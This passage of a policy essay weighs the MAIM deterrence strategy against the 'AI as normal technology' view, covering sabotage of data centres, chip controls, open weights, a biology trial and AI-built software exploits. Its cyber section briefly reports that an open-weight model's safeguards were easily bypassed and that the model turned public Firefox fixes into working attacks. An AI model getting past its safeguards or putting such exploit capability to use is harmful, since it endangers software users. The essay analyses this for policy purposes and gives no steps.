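Most published criticism of MAIM comes from people who think superintelligence may well arrive. Mazarr restates objections he made earlier with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. The three argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. (MAIM's proponents would reply that they mostly mean cyberattacks on a few frontier projects.) The three also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify a war, and they fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

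Wildeford and Delaney point out that an incoming nuclear missile is unmistakable, whereas AI improves a little at a time, so a state can keep advancing without doing anything that clearly warrants an attack. They also argue that rivals can deter the sabotage itself. In 2018 the United States said in an official review of its nuclear policy that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China took that seriously, even the lower rungs of the escalation ladder would look dangerous. In the illustration, C may be closer to 20 than to 5.

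Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), worries about both false alarms and missed threats. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. They might also miss a new algorithm that mattered far more than the chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American counterparts. This uncertainty also gives each side a reason to strike first if it thinks the other is about to. Arnold wants better monitoring to reduce false alarms. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, better monitoring won't be enough, because every alarm about a rival's coming dominance will be false.

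Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems. Poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards conflict with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leaders or stealing their models. They say talks, inspections and a clear escalation ladder should reduce these dangers. They also argue that deterrence can work without clear thresholds. No enemy has taken down the American power grid by cyberattack, although the United States has never specified exactly what would bring a nuclear response.

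This is a good answer to critics who agree that the winner of the race could dominate everyone else, but not to Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that winning would bring such dominance. The comparison with the power grid is also weaker than it looks, because everyone notices a national blackout, but if companies hand over AI research to AI gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there may be no particular day on which a recursion begins.

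Mazarr comes closest to combining the two lines of criticism. Mazarr argues that superintelligence will emerge through a thousand small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and that many of its advantages will take years to become useful, so no single moment would offer absolute dominance. One can accept this argument and still expect superintelligence, so the case against threatening sabotage doesn't depend on the claim that AI is normal.

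### How governments have behaved

If MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, their governments should show some sign of regarding rival AI projects as threats to their survival, but Mazarr sees little. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which applying and spreading AI matter as much as having the best model, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than to that of *Superintelligence Strategy*. This is one analyst's reading of other people's reports, and the view in Beijing could change quickly. But Mazarr also notes the breakneck pace of AI investment in both countries, and governments that feared sabotage might be expected to show more restraint.

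There is better evidence that beliefs would matter in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result with game theory. In its simplest model, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although both economies would grow most if they cooperated. However, that model is a prisoner's dilemma, so the mutual harm follows from the pay-offs the modeller chose, and it doesn't show whether real governments see the pay-offs that way.

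States have now attacked data centres, but not for the reason MAIM gives, since none of the reported explanations mentions superintelligence. On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. NDTV's *Why Iran's drone strikes on data centres signal a new war frontier* calls this the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime, and RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* also considers it highly likely that the strikes were deliberate. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was also hit. Capacity's *Are data centres becoming targets in modern warfare* reports that Iranian state media linked that attack to the site's alleged support for "military and intelligence activities". IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*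 (2026) reports that in April Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed further strikes, on Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain, as a response to the killing of Iranians. Nobody could confirm those claims.

Iran's March strikes on Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain support MAIM's premise that data centres are easy to hit. They also show the harm a mistaken attack could do. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the strikes disrupted banking and payments. Building the data centres in remote places would not have prevented this, because the customers were elsewhere. An attack on a centre that only trained new models would disrupt fewer customers. Iran was also already at war, so the strikes are weak evidence about whether a government would start a war over AI.

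Covert sabotage would be much harder to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks, so the lack of any known case doesn't prove that none has happened.

The idea of attacking a rival's AI has at least entered American policy debate. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asks the American government to consider the feasibility of extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres, if China seems likely to reach AGI first. The proposal is not government policy, and OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) records wide criticism of the idea as reckless and notes that no such attack had occurred. Stokes makes no judgment about whether or when AGI will arrive, but still wants officials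 to start thinking about strikes. The argument from belief would lead a cautious government to do the same.

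## Would keeping powerful AI in few hands make the world safer?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect threats of sabotage to restrain governments but not terrorists, so their strategy also includes nonproliferation. Much of the dispute over nonproliferation concerns AI that already exists, so it can be tested against recent evidence more directly than claims about superintelligence can.

### What the strategy would restrict

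Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know where every advanced AI chip is. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips had stayed put. Engineers can also build some of the enforcement into the hardware. A chip can measure how long signals take to arrive from several landmarks, which locates it to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is usually enough to identify the country, and the chip could switch itself off if it were in an unauthorised one.

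The next measure is securing model weights, the trained parameters that let anyone who holds them run a model. Companies would guard the weights well enough to stop well-funded terrorists and disloyal staff, but not a superpower's best spies. Stopping those spies could take years and would drive away the Chinese researchers on whom American companies depend. This measure also includes the proposed ban on open-weight models with expert virology skills, because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

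The last lever covers AI that companies offer to the public. Developers would train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and verify the identity of customers, such as virologists, who have good reason to ask for sensitive help. Governments would test these safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues expect each safeguard to fail sometimes and rely on the others to catch what it misses.

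They decide which technologies need such treatment by whether each one helps attackers or defenders more. If it favours defenders, it should spread widely. If it favours attackers but does only local harm, restrictions are debatable. If it favours attackers and the harm can grow into a catastrophe, it should not spread freely.

The last group, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, includes AI that can help someone make a biological weapon or attack infrastructure. A pathogen keeps copying itself while scientists look for a cure, and many viruses still have none. Defenders of power and water systems have to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. These systems often run software that nobody has updated for years or even decades, because the system can't stop for repairs or the software's maker has gone out of business.

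They start with chips because chips are physical objects and hard to make, like enriched uranium. They also report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to build a model and its performance on standard tests. This is good evidence that whoever has the most chips will tend to have the best AI. But a terrorist needs only AI that is good enough to do harm, and the computing power needed to reach any given level of performance keeps falling.

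### The case against restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that many organisations publish their code, data and training methods. States and rich companies can easily afford the training, so keeping powerful AI from them would take unprecedented international coordination. Falling costs are central to the objection, because more groups can afford training as algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper. A government trying to stop the spread would have to adopt increasingly draconian measures, and criminals would ignore its licensing rules.

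The point about states is a weak objection to a strategy that accepts that several superpowers will have advanced AI. The point about costs is much stronger because it also applies to terrorists.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions, even if they worked, would create single points of failure. Many products would be built on a few companies' models, so a flaw in one model would expose every product that used it. They cite as a precedent the computer worms of the 2000s that targeted Microsoft Windows. A society that relied on restriction would also be poorly prepared if someone leaked a model's weights or an adversary learned to train its own model. Only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access to the best models that safety research needs.

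Under MAIM, rivals can threaten one another's AI projects only while the most powerful AI depends on a small number of large data centres. Deterrence therefore requires a concentration close to what Narayanan and Kapoor consider fragile. Even if inspections helped attackers avoid the data centres that serve ordinary customers, those customers would suffer if sabotage crippled the company they rely on.

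Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that if developers made their models useless for finding software flaws, defenders would lose a tool while determined attackers could train their own models. Google, for example, has added language models to the software it uses to search open-source programs for flaws, and the models find some that older methods miss. Their argument is a good one against blanket refusals but weaker against identity checks, which are meant to let trusted customers keep using the capability.

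Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience instead. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it will be used for marketing or fraud, so they would put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. Against biological weapons, they would control dangerous materials and equipment. These defences work whether the attacker learned the method from a chatbot or a website, and they keep working after a model leaks.

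### Thompson's challenge and the reply

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised the normal-technology essay and agreed that the economic evidence mostly fits it, since growth is average and American unemployment is below 5%. But Thompson worried about what would happen if the essay proved wrong. Thompson cited Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that AI will be improving itself by 2028, and suggested that the first country to build such AI might gain a lasting advantage in global power.

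In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on misuse and do not take up that suggestion, although it is the premise on which MAIM rests. They describe Thompson as arguing that AI has dangerous abilities which even its developers fail to foresee, and that these justify "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from selling certain products. They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

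- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that has not yet happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through emergency powers.

The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. A ban on publishing the weights of an expert virologist model would have the first two marks, but not the third if legislatures approved it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that precaution is always wrong, so the test allows a narrow ban if the danger is great enough and nothing milder would work.

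Proponents of the "AI as normal technology" view fear that narrow bans would not stay narrow. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software, which online banking and shopping later came to rely on. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the encryption controls, and Congress passed a much narrower version of Feinstein's bill. These cases are good evidence that governments overreach at first, but they also show that governments can later loosen their restrictions.

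Narayanan and Kapoor make several concessions in their reply. They call export controls on chips "a modest intervention" on which reasonable people can disagree. They accept that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. They also recall that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders until better software and faster repairs restored it. That disruption cost businesses billions of dollars, but a similar one involving a contagious pathogen could kill a great many people, which is a reason to accept more precaution in biology than in computing.

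Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the American federal government is bad at all of these. That makes their own proposal look slower and less certain. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that nonproliferation is no permanent solution and say that it "gives time" to build resilience. The two sides therefore differ mainly over how much time restrictions can provide and whether governments would use it.

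### How far apart are they?

Narayanan and Kapoor define nonproliferation broadly, to include licences for building AI, general bans on open-weight models and training models to forget dangerous skills. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a narrower strategy. They reject licensing AI developers because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Instead, they would make developers partly liable for catastrophic misuse. They aim to stop rogue actors, although their example of smuggling is a shipment of chips diverted from Singapore to China.

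| Measure | Hendrycks and colleagues | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Essential, with much stricter tracking | Modest, but poor at stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading |
| Licences to develop AI | Against | Against |
| Ban on open weights | Only above a danger threshold | Against, though they advise caution about promoting open models |
| Liability for developers | In favour | Better than rules made in advance, but causation is hard to prove |
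| Testing before release | Mandatory for weapons-related risks | Could help defenders if done well |
| Screening of DNA orders | Cite it as a model for AI companies | Want it improved |
| Stronger infrastructure | Build it in the time that restrictions buy | Build it now |

Despite their rhetoric, the two sides agree on several policies. Both support screening DNA orders and strengthening infrastructure, and neither would let companies withhold information about dangerous capabilities from governments. Narayanan and Kapoor write that transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers already have support from both sides of the wider debate, but that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on these.

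The conflict is over open weights. A government can improve hospitals' computer security and track chips at the same time, but it can't publish a model's weights and also keep them from terrorists.

### How much time can restrictions buy?

Narayanan and Kapoor say publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

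Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own index of general ability, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can finish. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at skills relevant to hacking and security.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best Chinese model | General | 93 days |
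| Raschka, best American model | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor, with two qualifications. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gap longer. The figures also reflect companies' freedom to publish what they like. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. An international ban on the most dangerous models might lengthen the gap considerably, but an American ban alone would not, because terrorists could still download the Chinese model, which is the better one.

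Chip controls seem to constrain Chinese AI developers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times (2026) reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing overseas. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes similar pressure on other Chinese developers, from the new rule and from American companies' efforts to stop rivals copying their models.

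Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and an open-weight model falls another day behind each day until a better one replaces it. If Moonshot were the only company publishing strong models, such a delay would increase the gap just before its next release from about eight months to about 14. Other companies also publish models, so the true effect would be smaller. Moonshot's forecast also comes from unnamed sources and could be wrong.

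Developers can also get around the controls. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports allegations that Moonshot used restricted Nvidia hardware and extracted capabilities from American models to build Kimi K3. If the allegations are true, the controls failed to stop a company the industry was watching closely. A terrorist group would find it much harder to assemble thousands of chips unnoticed, but it wouldn't need them if it could download a finished model.

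### Biology

Hendrycks and colleagues cite AI systems that beat experts on many virology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps beginners do the practical work. Among 153 novices in a real laboratory, AI help made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that biological attacks depend on materials, equipment and practical skill that instructions can't supply.

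The trial is not conclusive, partly because it used models from mid-2025 and AI has improved a great deal since. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and trained biologists might gain more from AI than novices do. The trial does suggest that a written virology test is a poor way to decide which models governments should ban. A threshold based on laboratory trials would be more defensible, but trials take months and developers release new models faster than that.

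### Attack and defence in computing

The two sides are partly talking about different software systems. Narayanan and Kapoor say automated searches for flaws tend to help defenders, who can find and fix the flaws in their own programs first. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be resilient, but they worry mainly about infrastructure that nobody updates.

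Even well-maintained software is exposed, because when a developer publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and exploit it before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could do this to Firefox. It built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Visiting a web page would have been enough to let the attacker read files on a user's computer.

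Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most two days, though the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments. No provider's safeguards stopped them. The same model failed against Chrome after similar spending. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic also found that the model's safeguards were easy to bypass and that it could build attacks nearly as well as Anthropic's own Mythos Preview.

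Attackers may not need to see the published fix to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, before any public fix existed. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw quiet while they repair it, but that doesn't work if attackers can find the flaw from a rumour.

Defenders have had successes too. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the model also suggested fixes, and that Mozilla has begun sending out updates. The same model built 948 working attacks on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Nobody has added up the gains on each side, and Ament and colleagues explicitly decline to say which side open-weight models help more overall.

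The Firefox experiments do show that speed of repair matters a great deal. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster, which is the kind of resilience Narayanan and Kapoor favour. But early access to the best models also helps. Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that give defenders this access, and a lead of six or seven months over open-weight models lets defenders find and fix many flaws before attackers have comparable tools.

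That lead helps a waterworks much less if it hasn't updated its software in ten years. Such infrastructure is one of the best reasons Hendrycks and colleagues give for thinking that AI favours attackers, but a delay of a few months does little for systems that go unrepaired for decades. To protect them by restriction alone, governments would have to keep capable models out of circulation for as long as the old software stays in use. Replacing the software or disconnecting it from the internet would be expensive but looks easier.
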